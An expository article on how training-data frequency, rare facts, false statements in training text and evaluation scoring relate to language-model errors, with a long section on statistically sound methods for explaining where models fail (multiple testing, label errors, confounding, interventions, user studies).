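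BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of general-knowledge questions about facts with about ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those about facts with about 10,000. To check whether questions about rare facts were harder in themselves, the researchers tested people on a second set of questions. People did best on the rare facts, but they had the relevant text in front of them. Their results therefore show that the questions weren't harder to understand, but don't show whether the facts were equally easy to recall.

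Kandpal and colleagues found stronger evidence in a retraining experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of web pages. They then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted all the documents they had counted for those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had many documents before the deletion, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

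Because both models answered the same questions, question difficulty can't explain the drop. The deletion removed about 30% of C4, which made the second model slightly worse in general. Deleting the same amount of text at random would show how much of the drop comes from this general decline. The experiment compares many documents with none, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model gains between, say, ten documents and a thousand.

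Artificial tasks make it easier to keep difficulty constant. DataAlchemy's "rotate" is one of 25 shift ciphers, which differ only in how many places each letter moves, so the same procedure decodes them all. According to *Embers of Autoregression*, the most common shifts in C4 are 1, 3 (which Julius Caesar used) and 13 (a convention on online message boards). GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with these shifts and less than 3% with any other. The paper also varied how probable the text itself was by comparing ordinary sentences with strings of shuffled words.

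| What varies | Task | GPT-4's accuracy, common or probable | GPT-4's accuracy, rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of task | decoding a shift of 1 or 2 | 82% | 2% |
| Output | decoding a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Input | encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

The probability of the correct output affects accuracy because a model that cannot reliably decode the letters tends to produce likely text instead. When GPT-4 was given a sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

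Frequency doesn't explain all of these results. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. This may be because GPT-4's training data, which is secret, contains a different mix of documents.

The same researchers later tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*). Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable outputs to 92% for the most probable. Whether a task was common or rare mattered much less than before. On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on both versions, and a difference appeared only when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with *i*, it was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

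When a model gets nearly everything right, an effect of rarity may not show in its accuracy. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the second, rarer task. Current models are much stronger than o1-preview, so the length of their reasoning may be a more sensitive measure of rarity's effect than their error rate.

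### Facts that occur only once

Under certain assumptions, a model's error rate has a lower limit that depends on frequencies in the training data. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala derived such a limit in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends it to models that can answer "I don't know". The limit applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

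Suppose a training text states a birthday ten times: five times for Einstein, three times for Marie Curie, and once each for two people with an obituary. Two of the ten statements concern someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. The mathematician Alan Turing found that this rate estimates the probability that the next statement will be about someone new. If users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern birthdays the model has never seen. It can only guess those, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its error rate will also be about 20%. (Ten statements are far too few for a good estimate.)

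The limit therefore comes from facts missing from the training data. Facts that occur once matter here only because they indicate how many are missing. A model could memorise every fact it has seen and still be wrong about 20% of the time. The theorem doesn't address whether a model also has more trouble with a fact it has seen once than with one it has seen a thousand times.

Let *s* be the singleton rate, *N* the number of training examples and *W* the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays). If *W* varies between questions, the formula uses the smallest value. With a probability of at least 99%,

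error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*,

where *δ* measures how poorly calibrated the model is. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and *δ* = 0, the limit is 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with one million. With 10,000 examples it is below zero and says nothing.

The theorem assumes that the right answers are random and independent of each other, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training text contains no false statements, and that the test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. False statements in the training text would probably raise the error rate further.

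The model assigns some answers a probability above 1/*W*. *δ* is the difference between the total probability of these answers under the model and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, because if it were large, the model could predict the training text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

A model can avoid these errors by abstaining. It makes no false statements if it answers correctly whenever it has seen the birthday and says "I don't know" to the other 20% of questions. But the training text always gives a date, while the model is certain of "I don't know" for those questions, so *δ* is 20% and the lower limit disappears. To avoid false statements, the model therefore has to depart from the training distribution, which later stages of training can make it do.

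Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual scoring discourages models from saying "I don't know". If that answer counts as wrong, the model in the example has an accuracy of 80%, and guessing would raise it to 80.05%. They suggest telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

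One simple way to make a model abstain is to ask it each question twice and accept an answer only if the two agree. In one test on 4,326 factual questions, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but its scores with a one-point penalty for wrong answers imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of the total. Anyone who analyses errors on rare facts should therefore label abstentions separately, because counting them as errors makes the more cautious version look worse.

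*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relation on simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of facts that occurred only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 50%. The share of false statements stayed below the singleton rate because calibration also got worse, as the formula allows. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples worsened calibration further and, in some cases, halved the number of false statements.

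Rarity does not explain some other false statements well. Language models often invent references to books and articles, although most real publications appear in many places, such as journals, personal websites and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### False rules in the training text

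False statements in the training text can also cause a model to make errors, even on common topics. Krestnikov (2026) studied this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using small networks trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. The false solutions contained random mistakes in one version of the data, and consistently followed one false rule for each type of problem in the other.

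Researchers usually test a preference for the truth by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of a single false one, which can be misleading. Suppose a problem has ten possible false solutions, and a network that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each false one 5%. The correct solution is more likely in every comparison, even though the false solutions together are just as likely. Krestnikov therefore divides the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of the correct solution and all possible false ones, so that a result of 50% means no preference.

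The table shows the results for networks with 86 million parameters.

| Measure | Random mistakes | One false rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution's share of the probability | 59.0% | 48.8% |
| Test problems solved correctly | 52.8% | 35.5% |

The networks had a modest preference for correct solutions over random mistakes, but none over solutions that followed a consistent false rule. In the latter case, they preferred the correct solution 48.8% of the time, slightly less than half mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter. When false solutions outnumbered correct ones by three to two, the networks preferred the false one in 72% of cases, and at four to one, in 90%.

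Frequency bands would miss errors that come from widely repeated falsehoods. The bands are based on how often a topic occurs, with true and false statements counted together, so a widely repeated falsehood would be classed as familiar material and expected to cause few errors. To find such errors, researchers would have to count the true and false statements separately.

Krestnikov at first explained the results through minimum description length. One false rule takes few bits to describe, while random mistakes take many, so a network that compresses its data should favour the truth over random mistakes but not over a single false rule. The main evidence was an experiment that varied the number of false rules. The correct solution beat a single false solution in 47% of comparisons when there was one false rule and in 79% when there were two. But its share of the total probability barely changed,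 from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule only split the same false probability between two solutions. Krestnikov withdrew the experiment as evidence and now treats compression as a motivation for the work rather than an established mechanism.

The remaining findings have limits too. Networks with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth on the main data. The correct solution, with a share of 55.6%, did beat one false rule of a different design, and it is unclear why. The results may not apply to large commercial models, because the largest networks had about 3 billion parameters and nearly all the experiments used mathematics problems.

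### Tracing answers to open training data

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI have public training data, so researchers can look up what a model learned from. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for passages that match a model's output. For each word of the output, the tool finds the longest run of text starting there that also occurs in the training data, then discards any run that lies inside a longer one (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

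A match shows that the text occurred in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. In a sample answer about Celine Dion, one match is "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from an article about almost any singer. The tool also misses sources that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a program breaks the matching text into short pieces shared by many documents, so the true source no longer ranks first.

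Matches may also occur in parts of an answer that matter little. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in its reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. But the decisions may be much shorter than the reasoning, and would then contain few matching tokens even if the model had copied all of them. The percentage of tokens that match within each part would be more informative.

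*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 2's accuracy on facts from its training data with its accuracy on events after its release. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered 80% to 83% of multiple-choice questions about the training facts and 44% of those about later events. This gap overstates the effect of having seen a fact, because the researchers dropped every question about later events that any of three OLMo models had answered correctly in 11 attempts without answer options. They did this to remove events the models might have known about, but it also left questions the models tended to get wrong, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge.

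Ye and colleagues also looked at facts about people and things that occur exactly once in the training data. The models' answers about these were right only 54% of the time, but a simple classifier that read the models' internal activity scored 84%. The gap narrowed in larger models. Ye and colleagues conclude that the models had stored many rare facts but failed to retrieve them.

How often a fact occurs in the training data does not reliably predict whether a model will learn and retain it. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts during training and found that models forgot some that had occurred more than 1,000 times in the preceding stretch of training and learned some that had occurred ten times or fewer. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) studied models that received further training on updated facts. How often a person or place occurred was the best predictor of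 whether a model learned the update, but the models often forgot updates later, even for frequent names.

Names that are common in the training data can also cause errors. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that early in training, OLMo-2 compares things such as the areas of two countries by how often their names occur. A model that assumes the more frequently named country is larger will be wrong whenever the other one is larger. The researchers retrained the smallest model from scratch and found this pattern, which data on the final model alone would not have revealed, within the first 1,000 training steps, before the earliest version that the developers had released.

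For models with secret training data, researchers can only estimate frequencies from public text. This works surprisingly well for common facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for the same questions in five public collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A commercial model's data probably ranks many facts in a similar order, but researchers can infer little from the ranking about whether a particular fact occurs once, twice or not at all. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the singleton rate for such a model or trace a wrong answer to its source. They also can't delete the relevant documents and retrain the model, which is the most direct way to test whether those documents caused the error.

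## When a description of errors is an explanation

Deleting documents and retraining the model tests a cause directly, but few error analyses include such a test. Most only describe where the errors are, and some present that description as the reason for them. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), for example, criticizes benchmarks for showing when models fail but not why. Its method sorts the errors of 83 models on 35 data sets into types such as misread questions and omitted details. The type "misread question" identifies the kind of mistake but doesn't explain why the model misread the question.

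Let R be the property that a description names, such as "the question is long". To get from "errors concentrate where R holds" to "R explains the errors", one needs five premises:

1. The concentration recurs on fresh data.
2. It is not a product of searching through many rules.
3. The error labels are right.
4. R does not merely stand in for something else.
5. Changing R changes the outcome.

### Fresh data

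A program that searches for errors picks examples because the model got them wrong, so those examples can exaggerate how badly the model does on similar ones. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues measured how often this misleads people. They trained a network to detect objects in photographs, then ran two slice-discovery programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of photographs with many errors. Fifteen computer science students looked at the groups and wrote down where they thought the network did badly, such as when detecting broccoli on pizza. For each description, the researchers collected up to 40 photographs that fitted it, whether or not the network had detected the object. They counted the description as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy for that object.

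The descriptions based on the two programs' groups were correct in 61% of cases. Descriptions that fitted their group well, matching at least 15 of the 20 photographs on display, were no more likely to be correct (60%). A program can easily group the pizza photographs that the network got wrong and leave out the ones it got right. The group then has an obvious theme, even if the network does no worse on pizza in general.

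A description can explain errors even if their cause never recurs. If a damaged lens spoiled one day's photographs, "taken on that day" explains the errors even after someone has replaced the lens. This is consistent with the premise, which requires a high error rate on other photographs from the same day that nobody used to form the description.

### Ten thousand candidate rules

Suppose a program tests 10,000 candidate rules and keeps those with *p* < 0.01, meaning that a rule unrelated to the errors would look this good less than 1% of the time. As with PREMISE's words, about 100 will pass by chance if none is related to the errors. If 50 are related and all of them pass, the program returns about 150 rules, and about two-thirds of them are false.

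One remedy is to search half of the examples for rules and test those that pass on the other half. Of the 100 false rules, only about one should pass the same threshold again. However, each half contains fewer errors, so the program may miss weak but real patterns. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) divides the data into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for weak subgroups, testing them for significance and evaluating the results.

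Another remedy is to make the threshold stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides it by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false find below 5%, each of the 10,000 rules would need *p* < 0.000005. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false finds among all finds. It sorts the *p*-values and looks for the largest *k* such that

the *k*-th smallest *p*-value ≤ 0.05 × *k* / 10,000,

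then accepts the *k* rules with the smallest values. If it accepts 50 rules, the threshold is 0.00025, which is 50 times more lenient than Bonferroni's. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares both with alpha-investing, which gives the search a budget for false finds, spends some of it on each test and adds to it after each success. This suits a program that tests its most promising slices first.

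The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains. Candidate rules often overlap in complicated ways, so Siegl and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which allows any dependence but is about ten times stricter for 10,000 rules. They estimate each *p*-value by comparing a subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance. If the model does better on every random subset, the estimate is zero and passes any correction. But with only 1,000 subsets, a zero estimate means the true *p*-value is probably below 0.3%, which isn't low enough when dozens of subgroups reach this stage. Drawing more subsets would solve the problem.

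The third remedy is a penalty for complexity, such as the bits that PREMISE adds for naming a word. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) also interprets description length as a correction for multiple tests. The penalty grows with the length of a rule, so nobody has to count the tests. Naming one of the 50 million pairs of words takes almost 26 bits, twice as many as naming a single word, so a pair needs much stronger evidence. However, the penalty doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false finds.

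Held-out data is also needed to estimate fairly how often the model fails where a rule applies. Even when the rule is real, the data used to find it usually overstates the failure rate, because the search selects rules that scored well partly by chance. EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests, so the evidence that its weak groups are really weak depends on the model's accuracy on held-out questions from those groups.

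If an analyst settles on one rule and then tests it once on fresh data, the evidence for that rule doesn't depend on how many others the analyst tried first. But if the analyst returns to the same held-out examples with another rule after every failure, each new test raises the chance that some rule will pass by luck. With 20 independent tests at a threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false success is 64%, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*.

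### Wrong labels

Suppose a scoring script marks the answer "5 km" as wrong because the answer key says "5". Of 100 answers that include a unit, the model gets only 10 wrong, but the script rejects 40. The rule "the answer includes a unit" then seems to predict errors with 40% precision. The pattern will recur in new data and remain significant after any correction for multiple tests. Changing the questions to ask for a bare number will also seem to confirm the rule, because the extra errors will disappear. Someone has to read the rejected answers to discover that the script is wrong.

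Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Errudite*, show that the size of an error category can depend heavily on how it is defined. They built a tool for grouping errors with precise queries and tested it on BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions by copying a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. An earlier analysis had put some of BiDAF's errors in a category called "imprecise answer boundaries", and Wu and colleagues asked ten experts to reproduce that category for the whole data set. One expert included answers that were off by at most two tokens on either side, and this group covered 22.1% of all errors. Another required a high overlap with the reference answer, and that group covered 13.8%. The largest group covered 45.2%. On average, the experts rated their confidence that they had matched the original category at 4.8 out of 5.

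Some of these near misses would satisfy a reader looking for the answer, so a description of BiDAF's errors that includes them partly describes where the annotators chose to begin and end a phrase.

Random labelling mistakes are less misleading because they are spread across all kinds of input, but they can still make a good description look bad when the model is accurate. If a model is wrong 3% of the time and the scorer flips 5% of the labels at random, 63% of the recorded errors are correct answers. A rule that matched exactly the real errors would then appear to miss most of the recorded ones.

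### A rule that stands in for the cause

In this made-up example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 160 wrong.

| Questions | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 60 of 100 wrong (60%) | 12 of 20 wrong (60%) |
| Others | 10 of 100 wrong (10%) | 78 of 780 wrong (10%) |
| All | 70 of 200 wrong (35%) | 90 of 800 wrong (11%) |

Long questions fail about three times as often as short ones. The probability of such a large gap arising by chance is less than one in a billion, so it would recur on new data and remain significant after correcting for 10,000 tests. But length makes no difference within the counting questions or within the rest. Long questions fail more often because half of them ask for a count, compared with 2.5% of short ones.

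An analyst can correct for this by giving both lengths the same mix of questions. Counting questions make up 12% of the total, so the adjusted error rate is

12% × 60% + 88% × 10% = 16%

for long and short questions alike. A developer who shortened the questions would therefore gain nothing.

*A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* calls a rule "specious" if its association disappears or reverses (Simpson's paradox) when one accounts for another variable. This variable, called a confounding factor, need not appear in the rule. A program that compares "long and legal" only with "long" and "legal" will therefore not discover that counting is the confounding factor.

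However, the table doesn't prove that length is harmless, because the same counts could arise if length did cause errors. Suppose the first row contained the questions where the model skipped part of the text, instead of the counting questions. Length would still make no difference within either row, but it could be causing errors by leading the model to skip text. Adjusting for skipping would then hide a real effect. An analyst should therefore adjust for things that influence both R and the errors, but not for things that R causes, and the counts alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

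Any number of factors could also be confounders. Counting may be a proxy for large numbers, which may be a proxy for something nobody has recorded. This is a good reason to change R directly and see what happens.

### Rewriting the input

Errudite lets users rewrite every example in a group with a single rule. Wu and colleagues used this feature to test whether BiDAF is distracted by names of the same type as the right answer, as four of their ten experts had independently suspected. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF picked John Debney, who had arranged the theme in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. BiDAF chose a wrong name, date or other entity of the same type as the right answer in 192 cases, or 5.7% of its errors.

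The mere presence of a possible distractor hardly affected BiDAF's accuracy, although those errors alone make the suspicion look correct. BiDAF gave the exact answer to 80% of all questions about entities, and to 79% of those where the passage contained other entities of the same type.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrongly chosen entity with the symbol "#" in each of the 192 passages. BiDAF answered correctly in 91 cases and gave a different wrong answer in 56. In the other 45, it still chose the same place in the text, even though that place now contained only the "#". They conclude that distractors do confuse BiDAF when it makes mistakes.

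This test needs a comparison, because a model whose first choice is removed will usually give its second, which may often be right whatever the reason for the original mistake. Removing wrong answers of a different type would show whether the type matters.

The ten experts also explored BiDAF freely in 90-minute sessions. All found at least one insight, and they rated the query language 4.8 out of 5 for usefulness. They rated the rewriting rules 3.6, and a few worried about unintended side effects. Nobody did the same task without Errudite, and the experts themselves rated the value of their insights. The study therefore shows that experts liked the tool, but not that it led them to more correct explanations.

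Side effects are a serious problem because a clumsy edit can change a prediction merely by producing text unlike anything the model has seen. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a language model to propose the edits. The method blanks out a few tokens in a program, has the language model fill the gaps with plausible code, and checks whether the prediction changes. If no small edit changes it, the method tries larger ones. In one example, a model at Facebook predicted that a change to a program would make the software slower. The model no longer predicted this when the method replaced the function "genHandle" with "genSimple", so "genHandle" was probably the reason for the prediction.

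For an edit to count as an explanation, the correct answer should change along with the prediction. Otherwise, the edit has only exposed an instability in the model. The method can't check this because it doesn't have the correct answers, but a programmer often can. If an edit to the colour of a button reversed a prediction about speed, the programmer would have good reason to distrust the prediction.

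Three Facebook employees looked at 30 predictions together with such edits. They found the edits useful in 25 cases and judged correctly whether the prediction was right in 26. They didn't judge any predictions without the edits, so we can't tell how many they would have got right without them. In a controlled experiment on ordinary software bugs, *Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2020) found only a modest benefit from giving developers pairs of nearly identical inputs, one of which caused a failure. In one pair, a program could read the number "0xfade" but not "0Xfade", so the capital X caused the failure. The 37 developers identified the cause of a bug 86% of the time with this help and 80% without it.

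All these edits explain single failures. *TRUE* tests descriptions of groups of failures by adding and removing the suspected condition, and uses Shapley values to divide the effect when several conditions occur together. Suppose a model solves 90% of ordinary problems, 80% of those with large numbers, 70% of those with a double negative and 40% of those with both. Adding large numbers lowers accuracy by 10 points if done before adding the double negative and by 30 if done after, so their Shapley value is the average, 20 points. The value for the double negative is 30 points, and the two values add up to the full 50-point loss.

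Intervention can also distinguish two causes of the same wrong answer. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) has a model pick evidence from a text and then answer a question about the text. When the answer is wrong, the researchers give the model the evidence that people selected. If the model had missed that evidence and now answers correctly, its first answer was wrong because it had not found the evidence. If the answer is still wrong, the model probably misunderstood the evidence.

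Some properties are hard to change on their own. Padding a short question makes it longer but also adds irrelevant text, and changing a question's subject from contract law to anatomy makes it a different question. An analyst can partly control for this by making other edits of about the same size that leave R unchanged. If those edits change the answers as often as edits to R do, R has no special effect on the answers.

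### What retraining proves

Developers often test a description by training the model further on examples that match it. For example, further training on sentences containing PREMISE's patterns improved a name recogniser more than training on random sentences did. This shows that the selected examples were useful for training, but not that the described property caused the errors.

The table of long and short questions shows why. If a developer picks 1,000 long questions for further training, about 500 will ask for a count, compared with about 120 in a random selection. The model gets about four times as much practice at counting, so it will probably improve more than it would with random questions, particularly on long ones. The developer could easily conclude that length was the problem. A better test would be to train one copy of the model on long questions that don't ask for a count,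 and another on short questions that do. If only the second copy improves, length predicted errors only because long questions ask for a count more often.

A failure to improve proves little, because the model may need more examples or be too small to learn the skill. Even a successful repair doesn't show that the original training data made the error inevitable. In the bracket experiments, networks trained on the same data had error rates from 0% to 100% on the same test strings.

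### Rules that only warn

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether R is a cause. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) builds on the idea of assessor models, which predict how another model will behave on new inputs. An assessor that reliably predicts errors is useful even if nobody knows why it works. In the made-up example, checking the 200 long questions would find 70 errors, while checking 200 random questions would find about 32. Checking only the 120 counting questions would find 72, but a computer can measure length without understanding the question.

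*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) provides a real example, using records of AI agents that failed at a task. Annotators had marked the turn where each agent went wrong. On 320 natural failures, a classifier that used only structural features, such as whether a turn came from the user or a managing agent, picked the marked turn 63.1% of the time. A classifier that used the words did no better, at 58.1%. A turn's role in the conversation is unlikely to have caused the error, but it helps a developer decide where to look first. On 148 failures with an injected error, the words were much more informative than the structure (64.2% against 44.6%). Success at finding injected errors may therefore be a poor guide to success at finding natural ones.

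A warning must still be accurate on fresh data with correct labels, but it doesn't have to identify a cause. It can stop working when the mix of inputs changes. For example, if users start pasting in long documents, so that only a tenth of the long questions ask for a count, the error rate on long questions will fall from 35% to 15%. Anyone who relies on the warning must therefore keep checking it. A developer who wants to repair the model needs to know the cause, because a repair aimed at length would fail from the start.

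### Whether descriptions help people

A correct description is of little use to people who can't apply it. In Johnson and colleagues' study of object detection, students wrote correct descriptions for 73% of Domino's groups of errors and 49% of PlaneSpot's, compared with 35% of random groups. Only Domino's advantage over the random groups was statistically significant. Three students saw each group. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the two programs' groups, and each gave a different one for 30%.

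Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether finished descriptions help people who work with an AI system. They recruited 225 participants to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw answers from a simulated AI, and some saw both the answers and warnings such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Participants who saw both did significantly better than those working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. Participants who saw both did not do significantly better overall than those who saw only the AI's answers, so part of the gain may come from the AI itself.

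The warnings helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. The AI often got these wrong. Participants who saw its answers without a warning did worse than those working alone, and the warnings removed this loss. The warnings made no significant difference on reviews with more than three exclamation marks, although the AI was right about only 20% of these. Since a review is either genuine or fake, participants could have been right about 80% of them by reversing the AI's answer.

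In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used a program to find groups of examples where people should or shouldn't rely on the AI, and a language model to describe each group. They taught people these descriptions before having them look for traffic lights in blurred photographs or answer MMLU exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. The table shows the participants' average accuracy.

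| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, advice during the task only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy significantly on traffic lights but had no effect on exam questions. Even the gain on traffic lights is little evidence that the descriptions helped, because simpler lessons, which used Domino's groups and gave only practice and feedback, led to an accuracy of 80.4%. The 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lessons is well within the range of chance.

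In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure for the exam questions, because someone may know that the AI is likely to be wrong and still be unable to answer the question. They taught 20 people the same descriptions and asked them whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when it would fail.

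The participants answered the same questions before and after, and there was no comparison group without lessons, so practice could explain part of the improvement, though it can't easily explain the differences between topics. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Nearly all the topics on which people improved appeared in the descriptions. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them.

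Descriptions can also help only if the model's errors form groups worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues looked for such groups in school mathematics problems sorted by 49 educational standards, setting aside one standard on which the models got everything wrong. They considered a group worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors, so a user taught about that group would still have no warning of nearly nine in ten errors.
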